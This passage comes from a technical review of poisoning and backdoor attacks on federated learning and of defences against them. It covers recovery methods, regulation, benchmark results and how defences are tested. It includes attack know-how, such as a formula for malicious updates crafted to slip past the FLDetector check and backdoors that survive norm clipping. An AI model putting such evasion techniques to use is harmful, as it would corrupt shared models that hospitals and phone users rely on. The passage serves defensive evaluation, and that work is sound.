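The safest remedy is to exclude the attackers and train again from the beginning. Every remaining client then has to repeat its work, which phone users may not tolerate. Cao and colleagues designed FedRecover so that the server does most of this work itself. During normal training, it stores every global model and every client's update. After excluding the attackers, it starts a new model and estimates what each remaining client would have sent at each step:

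$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + H_k(\hat w_t - w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the old model, $\hat w_t$ is the recovered model, and $H_k$ describes how client $k$'s update changes as the model changes. The server estimates $H_k$ from several rounds of records. Suppose client 1 sent an update of 1.0 for the first parameter when that parameter was 2.0 in the old model, and the server estimates from the client's records that this update falls by 0.5 for each unit the parameter rises. If the parameter is 2.6 in the recovered model, the server estimates client 1's update for it as $1.0 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$.

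Errors in the estimates can build up, so the server collects real updates from clients in the first and last few rounds, at regular intervals, and whenever an estimate looks too large. In a test on handwritten digits with 40 malicious clients and trimmed-mean aggregation, the backdoor worked every time before recovery. FedRecover and full retraining both cut its success rate to 1%, with a 7% error rate on ordinary digits, but FedRecover required an average of 88% less work from the clients. It also still worked when the detector missed some attackers or flagged some honest clients.

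The paper proves that the recovered model stays close to a retrained one, but the proof assumes a loss function with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have.

Storing the records is a more practical obstacle. The Japanese keyboard training ran for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each round, so storing ten million parameters per update would take about 780 terabytes. Ten hospitals training the same model for the same number of rounds would need only 1.2 terabytes. Secure aggregation rules the method out, and Google's 2019 design deliberately avoided keeping such records.

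*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes FAUN, a method that keeps only the last few updates from the malicious clients. The server averages these updates, uses a small set of clean data to find the most harmful variation, and removes it from the poisoned model over about ten rounds. Honest clients then train the model for about 40 more rounds.

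The next table gives their results on handwritten digits with 20 clients, six of them malicious. FedEraser, an older method, partly retrains the model and takes the size of each step from stored updates. Crab is a faster version of it. Before recovery, an attack meant to lower accuracy had left it at 70.4%, and in a separate run the backdoor worked 99.8% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy after untargeted attack (%) | Backdoor success (%) | Accuracy after backdoor attack (%) | Seconds to remove the backdoor |
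|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3 | 0.5 | 97.3 | 124 |
| FedRecover | 92.7 | 0.5 | 90.4 | 744 |
| FedEraser | 95.3 | 1.1 | 91.8 | 490 |
| Crab | 93.6 | 0.8 | 93.7 | 338 |
| Full retraining | 97.8 | 0.3 | 97.8 | 406 |

FedRecover took longer than retraining here. This doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues, because they found that it reduced the clients' work. Retraining gave the best model in every column and took under seven minutes, so a small consortium with a small model has little reason to use anything else.

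FAUN's printed equations also don't match its description. They subtract the malicious updates from the model, but ordinary training in the paper's notation subtracts updates too, so this would repeat the harm instead of cancelling it. Anyone using the method should check the signs first.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) starts recovery during training, as soon as the server detects malicious or inconsistent clients within a set window of rounds. *PDLRecover* (2025) extends recovery to training without a central server. All these methods require the operator to know who the attackers were. If the operator wrongly blames the rare-disease hospital, recovery will remove what the model learned about the disease.

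### Official guidance and law

The US standards institute NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and sets no requirements. It lists source code among the things an attacker may control, and gives random number generators and outside libraries as examples. An altered package or an undetectable backdoor would use these routes. According to the taxonomy, determined attackers can still get past robust aggregation.

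In May 2025, US security agencies including CISA and the National Security Agency issued *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They advise organisations to track where data came from, use hashes to detect changes, sign approved versions, and record the data's history in a log that nobody can rewrite. In a federated system, each client would have to do most of this, because the operator never sees the data.

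GovTech's guidance, which is also advisory, is the most specific to federated learning. GovTech advises operators to monitor update statistics for signs of poisoning and to consider robust aggregation. If some risk remains after they apply differential privacy, it advises them to document that risk and who accepted it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for high-risk systems, which must have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act uses "model poisoning" for attacks on pre-trained components, so the term clearly covers a base model with a backdoor. Corrupted client updates fit that wording less well, though the general duty to resist tampering should cover them. The article doesn't prescribe a particular defence.

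These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, which could include a pregnancy monitor sold as a medical device. A keyboard's word predictions would normally fall outside both groups.

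## How well the checks protect the model

Neither the EU AI Act nor the official guidance sets a required level of protection for checks, so operators have to judge them by experimental results. Researchers report up to four kinds of result. Accuracy loss is how much an attack lowers the model's accuracy. Attack success rate is how often a backdoor or other targeted attack causes the intended error. The false exclusion rate is the share of honest clients whose updates the check discards. Overhead includes computing time, traffic and anything else the operator has to supply, such as clean data.

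### Why one number misleads

A model can keep its accuracy and still carry a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and attack success in FLPoison, their benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. Under norm clipping, digit classifiers averaged 91.5% accuracy during backdoor and label-flipping attacks, but those attacks succeeded 75.6% of the time.

A low attack success rate can be just as misleading. In one set of tests on photographs, Krum held the rate to 9.4%, but its models classified only 44.6% of ordinary pictures correctly. Models trained with the median classified 69.5% correctly, but the attack succeeded 54.0% of the time.

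Zhang and colleagues combine the two measures in a score with a maximum of 2:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + 1 - \text{attack success rate}$$

A model scores 1.6 if it keeps all its accuracy but has a backdoor that works 40% of the time, or if it has no backdoor but has lost 40% of its accuracy. A hospital would want to know which problem its model had, but couldn't tell from the score alone.

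Overall accuracy can also hide failures on particular categories. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues showed this in *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) by training a model on a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 pictures in one category and 500 in each of the other nine. Under attack, the model's overall accuracy was 48%, which looks better than the 43% of a model trained on the balanced set. But its average accuracy across the ten categories was only 27%. The overall figure was higher because the model still got 64% of the common category right, and that category counted most toward the total.

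The same problem arises with clients. In a test on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each writer is a client, an attack cut the global model's accuracy from 82% to 66%. Accuracy was below 66% for most writers.

### Fifteen attacks against seventeen defences

FLPoison covers 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, image set, training algorithm and division of the data. The images are MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Every client takes part in every round, so the results apply more directly to a group of institutions than to a phone network. All 17 defences run on the central server.

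The next table gives average results for plain averaging and eight of the defences. Eight of the attacks use model poisoning to lower accuracy, and the other seven are meant to cause particular errors, mostly through backdoors. DnC (divide-and-conquer) finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the updates that lie furthest along it.

| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, digits (%) | Accuracy under model poisoning, photographs (%) | Success of targeted attacks, digits (%) | Success of targeted attacks, photographs (%) |
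|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on digits and 71.2% on photographs. FLTrust came closest to those figures under model poisoning, but its server had clean data from the same source as the clients' data. FLTrust was much weaker against targeted attacks on photographs, where Multi-Krum did best. Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging, however, against model poisoning on digits. FLAME kept the success rate of targeted attacks fairly low on both image sets without needing clean data, though it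 was never the best at resisting model poisoning.

Bucketing with Krum applied to the groups had the lowest accuracy under model poisoning, at 38.5% on digits and 41.1% on photographs. This supports Allouah and colleagues' objection that random grouping can spread the attackers' influence.

These averages probably overstate how well each defence protects the model, because they combine strong and weak attacks, and a real attacker would choose whichever worked best. On photographs, a simple backdoor triggered by a patch of pixels succeeded 74.2% of the time on average, while label flipping succeeded 9.1% of the time.

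Crude model poisoning did the most damage on photographs. Random noise cut average accuracy to 50.3%, and reversed signs cut it to 54.2%, though those averages include several defences with no robust way of handling extreme values. The subtler attack of Baruch and colleagues had little effect, leaving accuracy at 70.1%, even though it had done serious harm in their own experiments. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the published formula for setting the attack's strength, which gave too small a value for these photographs. A defence that passed this test would have beaten only a badly tuned version of the attack.

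### Uneven data and longer local training

Every defence did worse against model poisoning when clients had different kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues divided the images among clients with a setting of 0.5, which is between the values Allouah and colleagues called moderate (1) and extreme (0.1). FLTrust still averaged about 80% accuracy across the two image sets, while the next best defences, DnC and norm clipping, averaged about 66%.

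Under attack, FLAME's accuracy on photographs fell from 74.6% to 51.7% when clients took one training step per round. Average accuracy without any attack also fell, from 74.7% to 63.0%, so the attacks don't account for all of that drop. Against targeted attacks, the best combined scores fell from about 1.8 to about 1.6.

Model poisoning generally did more harm under FedSGD than under FedOpt. In FedSGD, each client takes a single training step before sending its update, and small deviations can build up from one round to the next. In FedOpt, which with the benchmark's settings amounts to federated averaging, clients train for longer before sending theirs. When every client had similar digit data, sign reversal cut average accuracy to 51.5% under FedSGD but only to 81.4% under FedOpt.

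Backdoors tended to work better with longer local training, which gives the attacker more time to fit the hidden behaviour without damaging the rest of the model. In the same digit tests, Neurotoxin's success rate rose from 15.2% under FedSGD to 74.6% under FedOpt. Clients in real systems usually train for many steps, so an operator who relies on FedSGD tests could worry about the wrong kind of attack.

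Both patterns have exceptions. Zhang and colleagues write that all the model-poisoning attacks did more harm under FedSGD, but in their results, Baruch and colleagues' attack on digits did more harm under FedOpt, where accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 88.7% under FedSGD.

A smaller set of digit tests also varied the number of attackers among 50 clients. Increasing it from 5 to 24 lowered accuracy by about 35 percentage points with Krum, about 20 with FLAME, and only about one with FLTrust or DnC. Krum's failure at 24 attackers is unsurprising because its guarantee requires more than 50 clients to tolerate that many.

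DnC resists attacks but is slow, taking 735 times as long as plain averaging, compared with 15 to 53 times for most rules based on medians or distances. DeepSight, which tests each client's model on up to 20,000 random inputs, took 1.7 million times as long. These ratios were measured on a small digit-recognition network, where plain averaging takes almost no time. Some defences also needed settings that didn't carry over from one image set to the other, and FoolsGold produced no results on photographs.

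### Six pitfalls in testing a defence

A defence can look strong because its designers gave it an easy test. Khan and colleagues examined 50 papers from leading venues and identified six common problems in how they tested defences.

| Choice made in the test | Share of the 50 papers | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Using only MNIST digits | About 30% | The model resists many attacks with little help from the defence |
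| Giving every client similar data | About 50% | Malicious updates are easier to tell from honest ones |
| Using slow training (FedSGD) | About 40% | Attackers get more rounds in which to do damage |
| Leaving out large networks of devices | 76% | The test misses the effects of scale on attackers, storage and traffic |
| Using only simple attacks | About 40% | A tailored attack may get through |
| Reporting no results for individual clients | 96% | The average can hide clients for whom the model fails |

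They retested three defences, with 20% of clients malicious in most tests. Their main attack estimates which way honest training is moving each parameter and pushes it the opposite way.

The trimmed mean lost less than 1% of its accuracy on digits with federated averaging, but up to 50% on CIFAR-10. On pictures of clothing, accuracy without an attack was 88% with moderately uneven data and 86% with very uneven data. Under attack, it fell to 80% and 59%, respectively. A stronger attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, tailored to the server's rule, reduced accuracy with very uneven data to 51%.

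FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates don't match the prediction. On images of digits and clothing, it found every attacker and flagged no honest clients, even after Khan and colleagues added small errors to the data. On FEMNIST it missed every attacker, because honest clients' updates differ so much that malicious ones don't stand out.

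Khan and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack on FLDetector. Each malicious client works out what the server expects it to send, then adds a harmful shift about as large as the usual prediction error:

$$\Delta_{\text{attack}} = \hat\Delta_k + R\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

Here $\hat\Delta_k$ is the update that the server predicts for client $k$, $d$ is the harmful direction, and $R$ is the average distance between predicted and actual updates. FLDetector missed at least some attackers in 30 of 32 combinations of image set, algorithm and malicious share. On digits with federated averaging, where it had been perfect, it missed all of them. In the worst case for honest clients, it removed 62% of them, which a count of caught attackers alone would not have shown.

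The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after training. After an attack, the repaired model's accuracy was 11 percentage points below the original on FEMNIST and 19 below on CIFAR-10. In one comparison, retraining from scratch with the same amount of work from clients reached about 80% accuracy, while FedRecover reached about 76%.

Faster training also left FedRecover less damage to repair. When its designers tested it on digit recognition, they trained the model with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, long enough for an attack to cut accuracy from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues used federated averaging, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered accuracy only to 96%.

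Three retests can't show how the other 47 defences would perform, and two of the researchers had designed the strongest attack used in them. But other reviews report similar problems. Raj P V and colleagues complain that methods are hard to assess because researchers use such different data sets, attack settings and metrics. *Defending federated learning against adversarial attacks* (2026), a systematic review of work from 2023 to 2025, lists the field's main obstacles as the lack of standard benchmarks, poorer results on heterogeneous data and difficulty with large systems.

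### How many attackers to expect

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the much smaller shares of attackers they consider realistic in a phone network, 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. They simulated 1,000 to 34,000 clients and drew 25 to 50 in each round.

With plain averaging, data poisoning reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning reduced it to 82.9%. On a set of shopping records, data poisoning reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 85.3%, and model poisoning reduced it to 76.4%. The results for FEMNIST are less clear because the paper reports the drop in accuracy from model poisoning as ten points in one place and about two in another.

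Norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all kept the loss of accuracy to 1% or less. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, the strongest model-poisoning attacks had no effect under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean and reduced accuracy by less than 5% under norm clipping. Because norm clipping doesn't require comparing clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues question whether a phone network needs anything more elaborate. They also found that limiting how many examples each client may contribute works well against data poisoning.

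The results for plain averaging are less reassuring than they look, because Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Their model-poisoning attack on plain averaging sends an enormous update, and they note that the model learns nothing more once the server has picked a single attacker. With 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 drawn per round, that happens after 200 rounds on average. The reported accuracy may therefore come from a round before the attack, while the final model is useless. The clipping results aren't affected in the same way, because clipping shrinks the enormous update.

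Khan and colleagues ran a larger test, training a model on posts from about 300,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, who served as the clients. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack did significant damage even though the server drew only 50 clients per round. It had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% were malicious (the threshold is given as 5% in another passage). The server also used the Adam optimiser, which limits unusually large steps and may have weakened the attack.

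Chen and colleagues (2026) agree with Shejwalkar and colleagues on the main point, and their threat model lets malicious clients share only their past updates with each other. *XFED* (2026) proposes an attack that needs even less cooperation, because each compromised client creates its malicious update without contacting the others. Malware could spread such an attack without the attacker coordinating the clients in every round. This makes a large attack easier to organise, but *XFED* acknowledges that successful attacks have typically required about 20% of clients.

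The main reason to expect trouble from fewer attackers is backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues didn't test. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction backdoor worked half the time with 0.01% of clients malicious, although norm clipping would have weakened it. Wang and colleagues' backdoors for rare inputs worked despite clipping, but with 0.5 to 1% of clients malicious. With Neurotoxin, a backdoor planted early may still work at release, though the attacker in that study was much stronger than a single phone would be.

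In small federations of institutions, Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective. They didn't test model poisoning there because they assumed that contracts and professional maintenance would prevent it. Where those safeguards fail, the results from the FLPoison benchmark are much more relevant than those from phone networks. No defence in that benchmark was reliable against every attack.

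The experiments support clipping and a limit on example counts as a sensible minimum for phone networks worried about lost accuracy. They don't show comparable protection against rare backdoors. A hospital consortium can't rely on dilution at all, and has to consider how much it trusts its members.

### The review points compared

The next table gives a favourable result for each kind of check, together with its cost and a known way for it to fail.

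| Review point | Attacker it can stop | Assumption | Measured result | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data on the client | An outsider who corrupts an honest client's data, or an accident | The client runs the check | Wang's filter raised accuracy from 85% to 91% by removing irrelevant images | It probably discarded many good images | The client's owner can skip it |
| Local training in a TEE | A client that changes the training program | Nobody has extracted the processor's keys | Mo and colleagues measured overhead but not resistance to poisoning | Up to about 15% more processor time | False data; physical attacks |
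| Proof of an update's size | A client that sends an oversized update | The limit suits honest clients | Lycklama and colleagues kept a backdoor on common images below 10% | For 262,000 parameters, ACORN sends 1,350 KB instead of 705 KB | A backdoor on rare images reached 50% |
| Edge server | Clients with unusually long updates | The edge server is honest | Tavallaie and colleagues reached 76% accuracy on digits, against 38% for Multi-Krum | Drops honest clients in groups without attackers | Short malicious updates |
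| Central filter | Clients whose updates differ from a trusted reference | Clean data resemble the clients' data | Zhang and colleagues measured 92% accuracy on digits for FLTrust, against 62% for plain averaging | Collecting clean data | Targeted attacks on photographs succeeded 46% of the time |
| Several servers with TEEs | A server that leaves out chosen clients | Most servers are honest | Wu and colleagues raised accuracy on the excluded images from 12.5% to 84% | About twice the training time | False data from clients |
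| Clients' votes on the new model | A client that replaces the model | Enough voters are honest and have useful data | Andreina and colleagues caught every attack in a test of at most 15 | Each voter downloads up to 22 models | Voters without rare examples outvote those who have them |
| Recovery after training | A client that the operator identifies later | The operator blames the right clients | Zhao and colleagues cut a backdoor's success from 99.8% to 0.3% by retraining | Honest clients repeat their work | A backdoor that nobody finds |

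The rows can't be used to rank the checks, because the researchers used different models, attacks and shares of malicious clients. For instance, the 92% for FLTrust and the 76% for the edge server both come from tests on digits, but the attacks were very different.

### Edge review against central review

All of FLPoison's defences run at the centre, as do the three that Khan and colleagues retested, so neither study can show whether a check works better at the edge or at the centre. A few other studies come closer to comparing the two.

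Tavallaie and colleagues compared their edge design with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean on a central server, under the same attack. The methods used different rules as well as running in different places, so a central server that also removed the longest updates might have done just as well. Their design also included a central check on each group, and the main results are for the edge and central checks combined. Alotaibi's claimed advantage over cloud-based methods has a similar limitation, because it also comes from comparing different methods.

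Andreina and colleagues ran the same test on clients and on the server, and the two together caught adaptive attacks that each had missed alone. This is evidence that different reviewers can catch different attacks. However, the clients judged a global model that the server had already assembled, so the experiment didn't test edge review, which has to happen before anything reaches the central server.

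None of these studies separates the effect of where a check runs from the effect of the rule it applies. An experiment could separate them by training the same model four ways: with no check, with a check at the edge servers, with the same check at the central server, and with both. The researchers would set the thresholds so that all three checked versions excluded the same share of honest clients, such as 5%. Otherwise the version with two checks could catch more attackers only because it discarded more updates.

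Tests should also vary where the attackers are placed. Suppose there are 100 clients in ten groups of ten, and ten clients are malicious. If each group has one attacker, the malicious share is 10% at every edge server and at the central server. If five attackers are in one group and five in another, the share is still 10% at the central server, but it is 50% at two of the edge servers, where a majority rule may fail. Another set of runs should make one edge server dishonest.

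The researchers should also vary how they assign honest clients to edge servers. In some runs, clients with similar data should share a server, as clinics in one region might. In others, the assignment should be random. Comparing the two would show whether an edge server protects the rare-disease hospital because the other clients on that server have similar patients, or excludes it because they don't.

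Secure aggregation should be tested in separate runs, in which the central server receives only group totals. Edge review might be worth having under those conditions even if it is less accurate than central review of individual updates, because central review would be limited to the totals.

The attacks should include updates with reversed signs, small shifts within the range of honest updates, a backdoor triggered by rare inputs, and an adaptive attack designed to evade the checks in use. For each attack, the researchers would report accuracy for every client, attack success on common and rare inputs, the honest clients excluded, and the time and traffic used. If each check alone catches 80% of malicious updates and their errors are independent, the two together should catch 96%. A result close to 80% would mean that both checks miss mostly the same updates, so the second adds time and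 traffic but little protection.

The experiment would also have to be much larger than most in this field. It would need about 200 independent attacks for each version to tell a 90% detection rate from an 80% one, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference.
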